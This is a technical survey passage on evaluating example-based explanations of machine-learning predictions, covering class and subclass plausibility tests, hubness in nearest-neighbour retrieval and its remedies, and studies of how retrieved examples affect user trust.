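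Suppose a model's probabilities for an input are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The model predicts cat, so the input's error, measured against that prediction, is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example labeled cat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has the error (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and one labeled dog with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the error (0.1, −0.2, 0.1).

| Training example | cos of errors | cos of inputs | Grad-cos |
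|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Dog | −0.65 | 0.95 | −0.62 |

The dog photograph looks much more like the input, but the cat ranks first because of its label.

This happens to some degree for every choice of probabilities. Let a be the size of the negative entry in the input's error vector, and a_z the size of the negative entry in the training example's. The other entries of each vector are positive and add up to the size of its negative entry, so the norms are at most √2 a and √2 a_z. If the labels match, e · e_z is at least a × a_z, so the cosine of the errors is at least 0.5. If the labels differ, a similar argument shows that the cosine is at most 0.5. With only two labels, the cosine is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

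So grad-cos passes the class test partly automatically. Any similarity measure would get a perfect score if every training example without the predicted label were discarded first, and grad-cos does something close to this. Its score of 0.996 shows that it uses the label, which the ordinary similarity measures in the comparison did not, but is little evidence of whether it finds better examples among those with the predicted label.

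The subclass test is more informative about this because the error factor doesn't distinguish between subclasses. With two merged groups, the factor is 1 for every training example from the predicted group. In a linear model whose inputs are word counts, which are never negative, grad-cos therefore retrieves the example with the predicted label whose raw input has the highest cosine similarity to the test input. On the AGNews linear model, it scored 0.72 on the subclass test, compared with 0.53 for raw cosine similarity over all the examples. Essentially the whole gain comes from leaving out examples with the other label.

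Neural networks are different because their gradients also cover the earlier layers. For a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR10, last-layer cosine similarity scored 1.00 on the class test but only 0.32 on the subclass test, compared with 0.54 for Grad-cos and 0.71 for all-layer cosine similarity. The earlier layers probably keep details that separate the subclasses, and the last layer loses many of them because it only has to separate two groups. Hanawa and colleagues likewise found that the error factor alone scored around chance on the subclass test with another CIFAR10 network, and concluded that the whole gradient is needed.

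### When the prediction is wrong

The class test covers all predictions, including the incorrect ones that the subclass test leaves out. When the model is wrong, passing the class test means retrieving an example from the class the model wrongly predicted. The linear classifier for CIFAR10 was right only 35% of the time, yet grad-cos passed the class test for practically every input, so for about 65% of inputs it retrieved a training example that supported a wrong prediction.

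Such an example can still be informative. One AGNews model labeled "ibm to hire even more new workers" as business news, although the correct label was science and technology. Grad-cos retrieved a business headline about IBM shrugging off an industry slump. Both headlines are about IBM and a similar type of subject, so a user can see how the model might have gone wrong. But the example also makes the wrong label look reasonable to a user who doesn't know the correct one.

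A neighbor with a different label can provide that warning. The same model labeled the sports headline "tougher rules won't soften law's game" as science and technology. The nearest training headline by last-layer cosine similarity was about a baseball team stuck in Florida before a game, and it was labeled sports. This neighbor fails the class test, since a sports story is no reason to predict science and technology. But it is more useful than a technology headline would have been to a user deciding whether to trust the prediction.

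The class test thus measures whether an example supports the prediction, not whether it helps the user judge that prediction. A system could serve both purposes by showing the nearest example with the predicted label beside the nearest example overall, and marking when their labels differ.

### The subclass test for a parser

Dependency parsing already has subclasses, so Ouchi and colleagues did not need to create any by merging classes. They trained the head-finding part of their parser only to tell correct links from incorrect ones, without showing it the subclasses of correct links, which are relation labels such as subject and object. For each link the parser found in held-out text, they retrieved the nearest training link and checked whether the two had the same relation label.

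In one example, the parser links "wrote" to its object, "novels". A training link from "published" to its object, "books", looks like a good reason for this prediction, but a link from "novels" to its determiner, "the", doesn't.

The table gives the percentage of links that passed. All four versions make predictions from training links, and the first column shows how the researchers trained each version.

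| Trained with | Measure | Penn Treebank (English news) | UD English (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dot product | 1.8 | 16.4 |
| Weights | Cosine | 67.5 | 51.5 |
| Training links | Dot product | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Training links | Cosine | 71.6 | 54.0 |

The parsers trained with training links found 96.4% of heads in the news text with either similarity measure. But the retrieved link had the right relation about ten times as often with cosine similarity as with the dot product, because the dot product returns the same few links for most inputs. Parsing accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a parser's neighbors will make sensible explanations.

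The scores slightly understate how often the neighbor matches, because Ouchi and colleagues count every misparsed link as a failure, regardless of which neighbor the parser retrieved. If the parser finds heads about as accurately in the held-out text as in the test text, 71.6% of all links corresponds to about 74% of correctly parsed links in the news text, and 54.0% to about 59% in the web text. The same adjustment narrows the gap between the two cosine versions on news text from 4.1 points to less than 2. Much of the apparent benefit of training with similarities may therefore come from finding more heads rather than retrieving better neighbors.

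Some failures look less serious than others. For the link between "your" and "appeal", the cosine parser retrieved the link between "The" and "food". This fails because "your" is a possessive and "The" is a determiner, but both links connect a noun to a short word that introduces it, and a reader without training in grammar might find the match natural. Ouchi and colleagues observed that when the head is a noun, the parser tends to retrieve another link whose head is a noun, whatever its relation. It did better with function words. For a link involving "If" in "If you are unsure", it retrieved the corresponding link in "If you feel this", which has the same relation.

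### Objections to the tests

The "your appeal" case illustrates a general objection to the subclass test, that people may accept broader categories than the test does. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that some users might accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, perhaps because both have eyes. They reply that designers can't assume every user will think of the same categories, so only an example from the same subclass is plausible to everyone. This is a good reason to prefer such examples, but it makes the test stricter than a minimal requirement, since a measure that fails it might still satisfy most users.

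Hanawa and colleagues also defend merging the classes at random, arguing that a particular grouping, such as animals and vehicles, would have given an advantage to any measure that happened to suit it. But a random group containing cats, ships and trucks has no common feature, so a network must learn to recognize each more or less separately. A network that learns "animal" could rely on features that cats and frogs share, and might represent the two less distinctly. Scores on random groups could therefore overstate how well a measure would do on natural ones. The parser's results don't have this problem, because "correct link" is a category that people use.

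Another objection is that a model may not encode the subclasses at all, so every measure that depends on the model would tend to fail. To check, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the representations from all hidden layers in two dimensions and saw fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR10 and AGNews. They concluded that the models capture the subclasses, though perhaps imperfectly. Low scores on CIFAR10 are therefore hard to interpret, because either the measure or the model could be responsible. If a network treats cats and frogs alike, a measure that retrieves a frog for a cat is faithful to the network, but the subclass test penalizes it.

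*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* rejects the class and subclass tests as misleading, because examples of one class can help a model recognize another. That is true of influence, and images of dogs did help a network recognize a fish. But Hanawa and colleagues designed their tests for explanations of the form "because similar cases were X", and a dog is not a similar case to a fish, however influential it was. The low scores of influence functions show that they are unsuited to this kind of explanation, not that they estimate influence badly.

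The same paper points out that the three tests don't measure whether retraining the model would change the examples. The researchers trained small networks on handwritten characters from different random starting points, then compared the top 10% of training examples ranked by grad-cos. Two networks trained on digits shared only 55% of these examples, and two trained on letters shared 35%. Both networks in a pair could pass the class test for every input and still show the user different reasons for the same prediction.

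The randomization test has critics. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that influence estimates from untrained models can be informative, particularly those from TRAK. One of its experiments flipped the labels of a tenth of 1,000 training examples and measured how well the estimates identified the mislabeled examples. If an untrained network can supply useful scores, a measure that ranks examples similarly before and after training may still be useful. A low correlation between the two rankings doesn't prove much either, because a function that turned the network's parameters into random numbers and ranked the examples by those would also pass the test.

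An example can pass the plausibility tests and still be a poor explanation. An AGNews model correctly labeled "some people not eligible to get in on google ipo" as science and technology. By last-layer cosine similarity, the nearest training headline was "breakthrough in hydrogen fuel research". It passes the class test because it has the same label, but few readers would see it as a reason. Cosine similarity between the words themselves found a far more convincing headline, "insiders get rich through google ipo", but this method would have chosen it whatever the model had learned. Ouchi and colleagues therefore call the subclass test a sanity check that detects only obvious violations.

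### Later tests

Many newer evaluations of relevance measures test effects on the model rather than plausibility. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would be without them. They judge their method by how sensitive it is to removing examples, how well it retrieves examples known to be relevant, and how useful it is for choosing small training sets.

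Yolcu and colleagues kept the class and subclass tests, which they regard as measures of similarity only, and added a test with a planted shortcut. They alter some training images of one class in the same way, for example by adding a mark, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They then add the mark to test images of other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. A good explanation should retrieve one of the marked training images. Suppose the marked class is "truck" and the network labels a marked photograph of a dog as a truck. An unmarked truck would pass the class test but wouldn't show the user what went wrong. Choosing at random passes the shortcut test about 3% of the time.

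Gu and colleagues tried to measure plausibility more directly in IAEval, an evaluation scheme that also covers three other qualities. They used two proxies. The first is the cosine similarity between the input and the retrieved text, computed with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. The second is the number of edits needed to turn the grammatical structure of one text into that of the other, where lower is better. They applied both to the 1,000 highest-ranked training examples for each test input. The table shows results for three of their four datasets, including LCQMC, a set of Chinese question pairs.

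| Measure | SST-2 meaning / edits | MNLI meaning / edits | LCQMC meaning / edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of representations | 0.305 / 19.15 | 0.156 / 35.71 | 0.406 / 12.53 |
| Grad-cos (last layer) | 0.304 / 19.14 | 0.153 / 35.80 | 0.406 / 12.54 |
| Representer points | 0.145 / 17.65 | 0.129 / 37.19 | 0.365 / 12.66 |

Cosine similarity and grad-cos are practically tied throughout. On SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews, representer points rank last on the proxy for meaning but first on the proxy for structure. Gu and colleagues suspect that this is because many SST-2 texts are incomplete sentences.

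These scores may not reflect what a user would see. A user would read only a few examples, but the scores hardly change with the length of the list. On LCQMC, the meaning score for cosine similarity is 0.410 for the top ten examples and 0.406 for the top 1,000. If the proxy captured what makes an example convincing, the top ten should score clearly higher. The meaning score would also be highest for a search that used the same sentence model to find examples, even though that search would ignore the model being explained.

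IAEval also tests stability, but a bad explanation can score well on it. Gu and colleagues call a measure stable if it retrieves similar sets of examples for similar inputs. On SST-2, the sets overlapped by 66% for representer points, compared with 10% for the other two measures. The researchers considered this abnormally high and looked for the cause on LCQMC. Representer points weight each training example by its error, and that weight is the same for every input, so a few examples with large errors kept ranking near the top. In a sample of 100 such examples, 26 were mislabeled, compared with 5 in a random sample of 100 training examples.

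In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) focus on training examples of this kind, which fit their own class badly. They measure "relevance", the average similarity between an input and the examples retrieved for it, and "correctness", which tests whether the examples reveal a rule they planted in the training data. One rule labeled all text messages in French as spam. After checking that the model had learned the rule, they explained its predictions for new French messages and calculated the share of retrieved examples that were also in French. They included examples that broke the rule, since these also bear on it.

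With five examples per explanation, relative influence had the highest relevance on photographs of dogs and fish, at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for influence functions. On the planted rules, its correctness was only 0.3, compared with 0.8. Nematov and colleagues explain that relative influence penalizes examples with large errors, and the messages affected by a planted rule have large errors because their labels are ambiguous. Removing outliers from explanations can therefore make the examples look more sensible while hiding the ones the model learned its rule from. However, the two scores come from different datasets, so the experiment doesn't establish how large this trade-off would be on any one task. Correctness also partly measures similarity, since a search for French messages would score perfectly on the French rule even if the model had never learned it.

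## Hubs: when the same few examples are retrieved for every input

When the parser built by Ouchi and colleagues compares links by the dot product, it retrieves the same few training links again and again. The researchers took 25,148 links from English web text that the parser had not trained on, and searched 204,585 training links for the ten nearest neighbors of each. In the version trained with weights, the link from ROOT to "find" (in "Please find") was among the ten nearest neighbors of 19,407 links, or 77%.

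The k-occurrence of a training example is the number of inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbors. A hub is an example whose k-occurrence is far above average. The table gives the training link with the highest 10-occurrence in each version of the parser.

| Trained with | Measure | Most frequent training link | 10-occurrence | Share of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dot product | ROOT → find | 19,407 | 77% |
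| Weights | Cosine | help → time | 82 | 0.3% |
| Training links | Dot product | said → airlifted | 22,493 | 89% |
| Training links | Cosine | force → Israel | 34 | 0.1% |

The lists have 251,480 places, so a training link appears 1.2 times on average. Thirteen links that each appeared as often as ROOT → find would fill every list. If the lists were drawn at random, the most frequent link would appear about nine times. The cosine versions therefore have hubs too, but users would rarely notice them.

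On this web text, the larger a version's biggest hub, the lower its score on the subclass test. Four versions are too few to establish a general rule, but the connection makes sense because a single link can have the right relation for only a minority of inputs.

### Long vectors

One cause of hubs is that some vectors are much longer than others. Suppose two inputs have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and there are three training examples:

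| Training example | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B = (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| C = (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A points almost exactly in the direction of one input, and B in the direction of the other. C is still the nearest neighbor of both inputs by the dot product, but of neither by cosine similarity.

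If inputs were spread evenly over all directions, C would rank first for 47% of them by the dot product and 11% by cosine similarity. Making C longer could raise the 47% to at most 50%, because C has a negative dot product with every input that points away from it. The parser's hubs appear on 77% and 89% of the lists, so length can't be the whole explanation. Most of the input links must also lie on the same side of the origin as the hub. This is plausible because training tends to move correct links close together.

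Hanawa and colleagues give a general condition for a long vector to win. Let q be the input's vector, u the vector of a suitable training example and v the vector of an unsuitable one. The dot product of q and u is at most ‖q‖ ‖u‖, while that of q and v is ‖q‖ ‖v‖ cos(q, v). So v outranks u whenever

‖u‖ < ‖v‖ cos(q, v)

This holds even if u points in the same direction as the input. If v is ten times as long as u, any cosine above 0.1 between v and the input is enough, so v can point up to 84 degrees away from the input.

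Ouchi and colleagues say only that norms are likely to be related to the parser's hubs, and they leave the cause to later work. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of norms because they trained the dot-product and cosine versions separately.

### Outliers in influence rankings

The same condition applies to any relevance measure that has the form of a dot product. Grad-dot has this form by definition. The influence function has it too, because

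g_xᵀ H⁻¹ g_z = (H^(−1/2) g_x) · (H^(−1/2) g_z)

where H^(−1/2) is the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. The same holds for the Fisher kernel.

In these measures, the examples that the model fits worst tend to have the longest vectors. For a linear classifier, the norm of an example's gradient is the norm of its error times the norm of its input. Suppose a model with two labels assigns probability 0.99 to one training example's label. The error is (−0.01, 0.01), with norm 0.014. The model might assign only 0.01 to a mislabeled example's given label, so that the error is (−0.99, 0.99), with norm 1.40. If the two inputs are equally long, the mislabeled example's gradient is 99 times as long. By grad-dot, the mislabeled example then outranks the well-fitted one for any input whose gradient has a cosine above about 0.01 with the mislabeled example's gradient.

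Hanawa and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR10 photographs. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and grad-dot selected only the very few training images with extremely long vectors, and the same images came up for inputs from different classes.

To fix the measures, the researchers kept the vectors but compared them by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity instead. The table shows how often the top-ranked example then had the predicted label, for one neural network per dataset.

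| Vectors from | Dataset | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Influence function | CIFAR10 photographs | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Influence function | News headlines | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fisher kernel | Handwritten digits | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Fisher kernel | CIFAR10 photographs | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
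| Fisher kernel | News headlines | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Grad-dot | Handwritten digits | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Grad-dot | CIFAR10 photographs | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Grad-dot | News headlines | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repair worked in every case except influence functions on CIFAR10. Their score stayed close to the 0.10 expected from a random choice, which means long vectors can't be the only problem there.

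An influence ranking can be accurate even when it lists the same example for many inputs. One badly fitted example might change a model's predictions for all of them.

### High dimension

Hubs can also arise when vectors have many dimensions, even if no vector is unusually long. Suppose we draw each coordinate of each point from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In three dimensions, some pairs of points are very close and others far apart. In 300 dimensions, almost all pairs are about equally far apart, because each squared distance is the sum of 300 independent terms whose variations largely cancel out. Researchers call this the concentration of distances. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) sampled 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions and found none below 20 and most around 25.

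When distances are so similar, being slightly closer to the mean of the data gives a point a large advantage. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so by the Pythagorean theorem

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A typical point has a squared norm of 300, and two typical points are about √600 = 24.5 apart. A point somewhat closer to the mean might have a squared norm of 251, which puts it √551 = 23.5 from a typical point. That is 1.0 closer, slightly more than the standard deviation of the distances from a typical point to all the others, which is about 0.9. The central point has this advantage for every other point, so it appears on many lists of neighbors.

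In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) credit Radovanović and colleagues with describing this effect in 2010. If we remove the most central points, the next most central ones become hubs, so the effect isn't caused by a few odd points. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either.

Normalizing every vector to length one places all the points on a sphere around the origin. If they are spread evenly over the sphere, no point is more central than another, and Salvy and colleagues found no hubs in such data. But a network's representations crowd together in some regions. Most neighbors of a point at the edge of a crowded region lie further in, so points in the denser part appear on more nearest-neighbor lists. Normalization reduces hubs but doesn't eliminate them, because these differences in density remain.

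Cosine similarities also concentrate. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) generated sets of 500 random vectors with between 2 and 10,000 dimensions. Once each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1, the standard deviation of the cosine similarities was about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.04 for the 768 dimensions of a typical BERT vector. As the number of dimensions grew, hubs became stronger, and small random changes to the vectors more often changed the nearest neighbor. If real representations behaved this way, a trivial change to an input could change the explanation. The effect may be weaker in practice, because random vectors lack the meaningful clusters that a network learns.

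### Hubs in current embedding spaces

Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in vectors from four image encoders and one audio encoder, using lists of five neighbors. They calculated how often the most frequent 1% of items appeared, as a multiple of the average, and counted antihubs, the items that appeared on no list. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of items would be antihubs. The ranges cover four image datasets, while the audio results come from only one dataset.

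| Encoder | Dimensions | Frequency of top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8–16.6 | 20–31% |
| Inceptionv3 | 2,048 | 5.7–12.9 | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4–6.5 | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0–10.1 | 20–26% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

DINOv3 is newer than DINOv2 but has stronger hubs, possibly because its vectors have four times as many dimensions. If a system explained predictions by retrieving the images with the nearest DINOv3 vectors, at least a fifth of the images would be antihubs, which never appear as an explanation for any other image in the dataset.

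In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) studied models that turn sentences into vectors and measured hubs by the skewness of the k-occurrences. Skewness is the average of ((N − μ)/σ)³, where N is an item's k-occurrence and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all items. It is zero if the values are symmetric around the mean, and a few very large values make it high. For four pretrained models, it was between 6.6 and 11.5 on messages from online discussion groups, but only about 2 on news and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Hubs therefore depend on the data as well as on the encoder. The discussion group data included 268 messages that were empty or contained only spaces, and ten of these appeared on more than 100 lists of ten neighbors, so a system that used such lists as explanations would repeatedly show users blank messages.

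Language models have hubs too. Nielsen and colleagues took 50,000 passages of 20 words each from Pile10k, a varied collection of text, and represented each passage by a vector from the model's last layer. For each passage, they listed its ten nearest neighbors among the others. A passage appears on ten of these lists on average, and they called it a hub if it appeared on at least 100.

| Model | Hubs | Highest 10-occurrence | Hubs after scaling to length one | Highest 10-occurrence after scaling |
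|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| OLMo | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |
| OPT | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Mistral | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| Llama | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |

Scaling the vectors to length one helped with Pythia, Mistral and Llama. It made almost no difference for OLMo and OPT, probably because their vectors already had nearly equal lengths. The hubs the researchers examined had little in common in meaning with the passages they were retrieved for.

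### Hubs that reflect real frequency

A high k-occurrence can also be appropriate. To predict the next token (a word or part of one), a language model compares the vector for the preceding text with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as the nearest neighbors of the text. In every model and text collection they tested, at least one token was among the ten for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 passages. The top hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which are likely to come next in many passages.

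The k-occurrence of these hubs also tracked their frequency in the kind of text being predicted. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation between the two was 0.71 with frequency counted in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with frequency counted in a collection of books. Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. Removing such hubs would probably make the model worse. The researchers also proved that the probabilities don't concentrate in the way distances do, unless the model assigns all tokens about the same probability.

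Comparing the vocabulary vectors with each other gave very different hubs, mostly junk such as long runs of spaces. Their k-occurrence was unrelated to how often they appeared in text. Junk hubs appeared even in the three of the five models where distances did not clearly concentrate, so concentration can't be the only cause.

Frequency is less likely to explain hubs among training examples than hubs in the vocabulary. The vocabulary contains "the" only once, so that entry gets all the matches, while a training set contains thousands of links between a noun and "the", which can share the matches. ROOT → find also appears on the lists far more often than its grammatical role would justify. Each sentence has one link from ROOT, and such links make up about 6% of the training set, but this one appeared on 77% of the lists. Developers could check any hub the same way, by comparing how often it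 appears with how many inputs it could sensibly match.

### Ways to reduce hubs

Scaling vectors to length one is the simplest remedy and takes almost no extra computation. In the parser, the largest hubs appeared on fewer than 100 lists in the cosine versions, compared with about 20,000 with the dot product. The main risk is lower accuracy. Of the two parsers that trained with weights but predicted from training links, the cosine version found fewer heads than the dot-product version.

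Centering subtracts the mean of all the vectors from each one. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Their mean is (10, 0), so after centering they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine similarity of −1. Centering needs little computation, but it can't help with Euclidean distance, which stays the same when we subtract one vector from every point. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) found that centering was not effective when searching for videos with written descriptions.

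Nielsen and Hansen tried a stronger adjustment called f-norm. For each coordinate, it draws one random number from a normal distribution for every vector. It then replaces the smallest value of that coordinate with the smallest random number, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, and scales each vector to length one. They combined f-norm with mutual proximity, which replaces the distance between two points with an estimate of how likely each is to be the other's nearest neighbor. Mutual proximity penalizes hubs because a hub is among the nearest neighbors of many points that are not among its own.

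On the discussion group messages, the combination reduced skewness by 69% to 83% in the four pretrained models. It also lowered the error rate of a nearest-neighbor vote by 7% to 9%, for example from 31.8% to 28.9%. This suggests that the new neighbors were more relevant, although part of the gain may come from f-norm preventing a few coordinates from dominating the comparison. On the news and Yahoo data, where hubs were already weak, the error rates hardly changed. Mutual proximity alone left some empty messages as large hubs, but with the combination every empty message appeared on between 4 and 17 lists.

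With f-norm, each adjusted vector depends on all the others, which is a drawback for explanations. Nielsen and Hansen added the test vectors to the training vectors and adjusted them together, so an input's neighbors could depend on which other inputs the system processed with it. Because the method uses random numbers, a second run could also give a slightly different list of neighbors.

Local scaling corrects for differences in density. One version divides the distance between an input x and a training example z by a factor that depends on their surroundings:

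d′(x, z) = d(x, z) / √(μ_x μ_z)

Here μ is a point's average distance to its nearest neighbors. Suppose a hub in a dense region has μ = 1 and is at distance 3 from the input, while another example has μ = 4 and is at distance 4. The input's μ is the same in both comparisons, so we can ignore it. The adjusted distances are 3/√1 = 3 for the hub and 4/√4 = 2 for the other example, which now ranks first.

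Salvy and colleagues compared seven remedies, averaging over 17 combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Remedy | Frequency of top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling to length one | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling, original form | 4.1 | 5% |
| Cross-domain similarity local scaling | 3.2 | 4% |
| Local dissimilarity | 3.3 | 1% |
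| Local scaling by the formula above | 3.1 | 3% |
| The same formula, applied repeatedly | 1.7 | 0% |

Repeating the formula makes the average distance to nearby points almost equal everywhere. Doing so gave the best result in all 17 cases. However, the system must first compute the distances between all pairs of training examples, about 21 billion for the parser's 204,585 links. After that, it only has to store one factor per example and multiply each new distance by that factor.

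Query-bank normalization, the method of Bogolin and colleagues, measures directly which items come up too often. It starts with a collection of sample queries, the query bank, and computes each item's similarity to all of them. It then lowers the score of items that resemble many of the sample queries. One version, the inverted softmax, gives item j the score

exp(β s_j) / Σ_i exp(β p_ij)

where s_j is the item's similarity to the new query, p_ij is its similarity to sample query i, and β is a constant. For example, let β be 10 and the query bank contain three queries. A hub has a similarity of 0.8 to the new query and to all three sample queries, so its score is 1/3. Another item has a similarity of 0.7 to the new query, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 to the sample queries. Its score is 0.99, so it moves ahead of the hub.

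Bogolin and colleagues report better search results across a range of models and datasets, without retraining. The method scales better than local scaling because it compares items with the sample queries instead of with each other. But poorly chosen sample queries can make the results worse than no correction. To limit this risk, they apply the correction only when the item that would otherwise rank first is also among the top results for some sample query. When used for explanations, the method could also penalize an example that is a good match for many inputs, because it doesn't distinguish such an example from a harmful hub.

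### Whether a corrected list still explains the prediction

Correcting only the list that users see can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a model adds up the input's dot products with A, B and C from the earlier example. For the input (1, 0), these are 1.0, 0.1 and 5.0, which total 6.1. C is a hub, but it also provides 82% of the score. If the system ranks the examples by cosine similarity for display, the user sees A, which is more convincing but provides only 16%, and doesn't see C.

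Showing C would be more faithful, but the user would learn little about this input, since C also comes first for (0, 1). A system could show both examples and note that C appears for most inputs.

Another solution is to build the correction into the prediction. The cosine parser trained with training links does this by using the same scaled vectors to compute the score and to rank the links it shows. It is about as accurate as the dot-product version, so in this case removing the largest hubs reduced neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Nielsen and Hansen's nearest-neighbor vote also predicts from the corrected neighbors, so it displays the same neighbors that determined the prediction.

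The parser could also reduce the weight of hubs in other ways without losing its fast mode. If each training link e has a fixed weight w_e, then

Σ_e w_e (h · h_e) = h · (Σ_e w_e h_e)

and the parser can still compute the sum on the right in advance. Scaling the training vectors to length one is the case where w_e = 1/‖h_e‖. Ouchi and colleagues did not try other weights, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

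A weight-based model doesn't compare the input with training examples when it makes a prediction, so correcting for hubs can't conflict with the way it combines them. Nielsen and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. The model compares a text with the vocabulary as part of making a prediction, whereas researchers compare passages with each other afterwards. They recommend reducing hubs when comparing passages. But a lower hub count doesn't show that the new neighbors reflect the model any better, because choosing training examples at random would also produce almost no hubs without explaining the prediction.

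## How people judge a model by the examples it retrieves

A user of the dot-product parser would see the training link from "Please find" beside most of its predictions, and might give up on the parser before finding out that it is usually right. Hanawa and colleagues say their plausibility tests matter because of this risk. They argue that users who see a senseless example conclude that the model has made an error, even when its prediction is correct. Because people tend to ignore algorithms they have seen err, these users eventually ignore an accurate model.

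The last step of the argument comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on "algorithm aversion". After seeing an automated forecasting system make an error, people preferred their own or other people's forecasts, even when the system was demonstrably better. The argument extends this finding from people who saw wrong forecasts to people who see correct predictions with bad reasons. Hanawa and colleagues did not test that extension on users.

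People can lose accuracy by ignoring a good model. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with 80 workers in each condition and 20 reviews per worker. People alone do no better than chance on this task, while the study's classifier was right 87% of the time. Showing workers its predictions raised their accuracy from roughly 50% to 61%, a relative gain of about 21%. Also telling them the classifier's accuracy raised theirs to roughly 73%, a relative gain of about 46%. So workers overruled many good predictions even though they had seen no bad examples.

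### Errors, examples and trust

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, tested how errors and examples affect trust. In two experiments with 349 people in total, participants saw a network's readings of handwritten digits and rated how correct each one was, from 1 to 5. One group also saw the three nearest training images with their labels. The other group saw three unrelated labeled digits, which the researchers did not present as reasons. The share of wrong readings varied from 3% to 60%.

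Trust fell as people saw more errors. In the first experiment, it dropped sharply between 3% and 30% errors and then leveled off. In the second, the group that saw 4% errors reported more confidence in the system than the groups that saw 12% or more. However, these participants only rated the system and never had to choose whether to use it or ignore it.

The nearest neighbors made no difference to trust in either experiment. They made no reliable difference to the ratings of correct readings, which averaged 4.73 with neighbors and 4.67 without in the first experiment. They did make errors look slightly less wrong. Wrong readings averaged 1.82 with neighbors and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 with and 1.24 without in the second. In a typical case, the network read a 6 as a 0, and the neighbors were zeros that looked like sixes. People still saw that the reading was wrong,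 but they could also see how the network might have made the mistake.

Bad examples may not lower trust if good ones don't raise it. The group that saw unrelated digits trusted the system as much as the group that saw real neighbors. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because nobody told the first group that the digits were the network's reasons, and nearly everyone can read a digit without help.

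Other studies have had more favorable results. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) studied explanations of blood-alcohol predictions. Hanawa and colleagues report that users were more confident in predictions explained by similar cases than by contributing features. Ford and colleagues, who describe the study as small, also report an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2020) in which 33 people judged a classifier of tree leaves that was right 71% of the time. Some ways of displaying similar leaves improved "appropriate trust", which the researchers measured separately for each prediction. Examples may therefore affect confidence in a particular prediction without changing a person's opinion of the whole system.

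### Whether a senseless example looks like an error

Most of the evidence on senseless explanations concerns highlighting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 60 participants in which meaningless explanations made it harder to see how well a system performed. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared two explanations of a system that detects fake reviews. They found the highlighted words arbitrary, which made the system less credible to them and made them doubt how it classified reviews. This result is expected from the argument, but it concerns participants' impressions, not whether they stopped following the system.

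Lai and Tan's workers, by contrast, apparently relied more on an accurate model when it came with a senseless explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalyzed the data and estimated how much each explanation added to the workers' accuracy. Showing two similar reviews from the training data added 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 11. Highlighting the important words added 10 points, and highlighting random words added 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so the workers most likely improved because they followed the classifier more often when its prediction came with something that looked like a reason.

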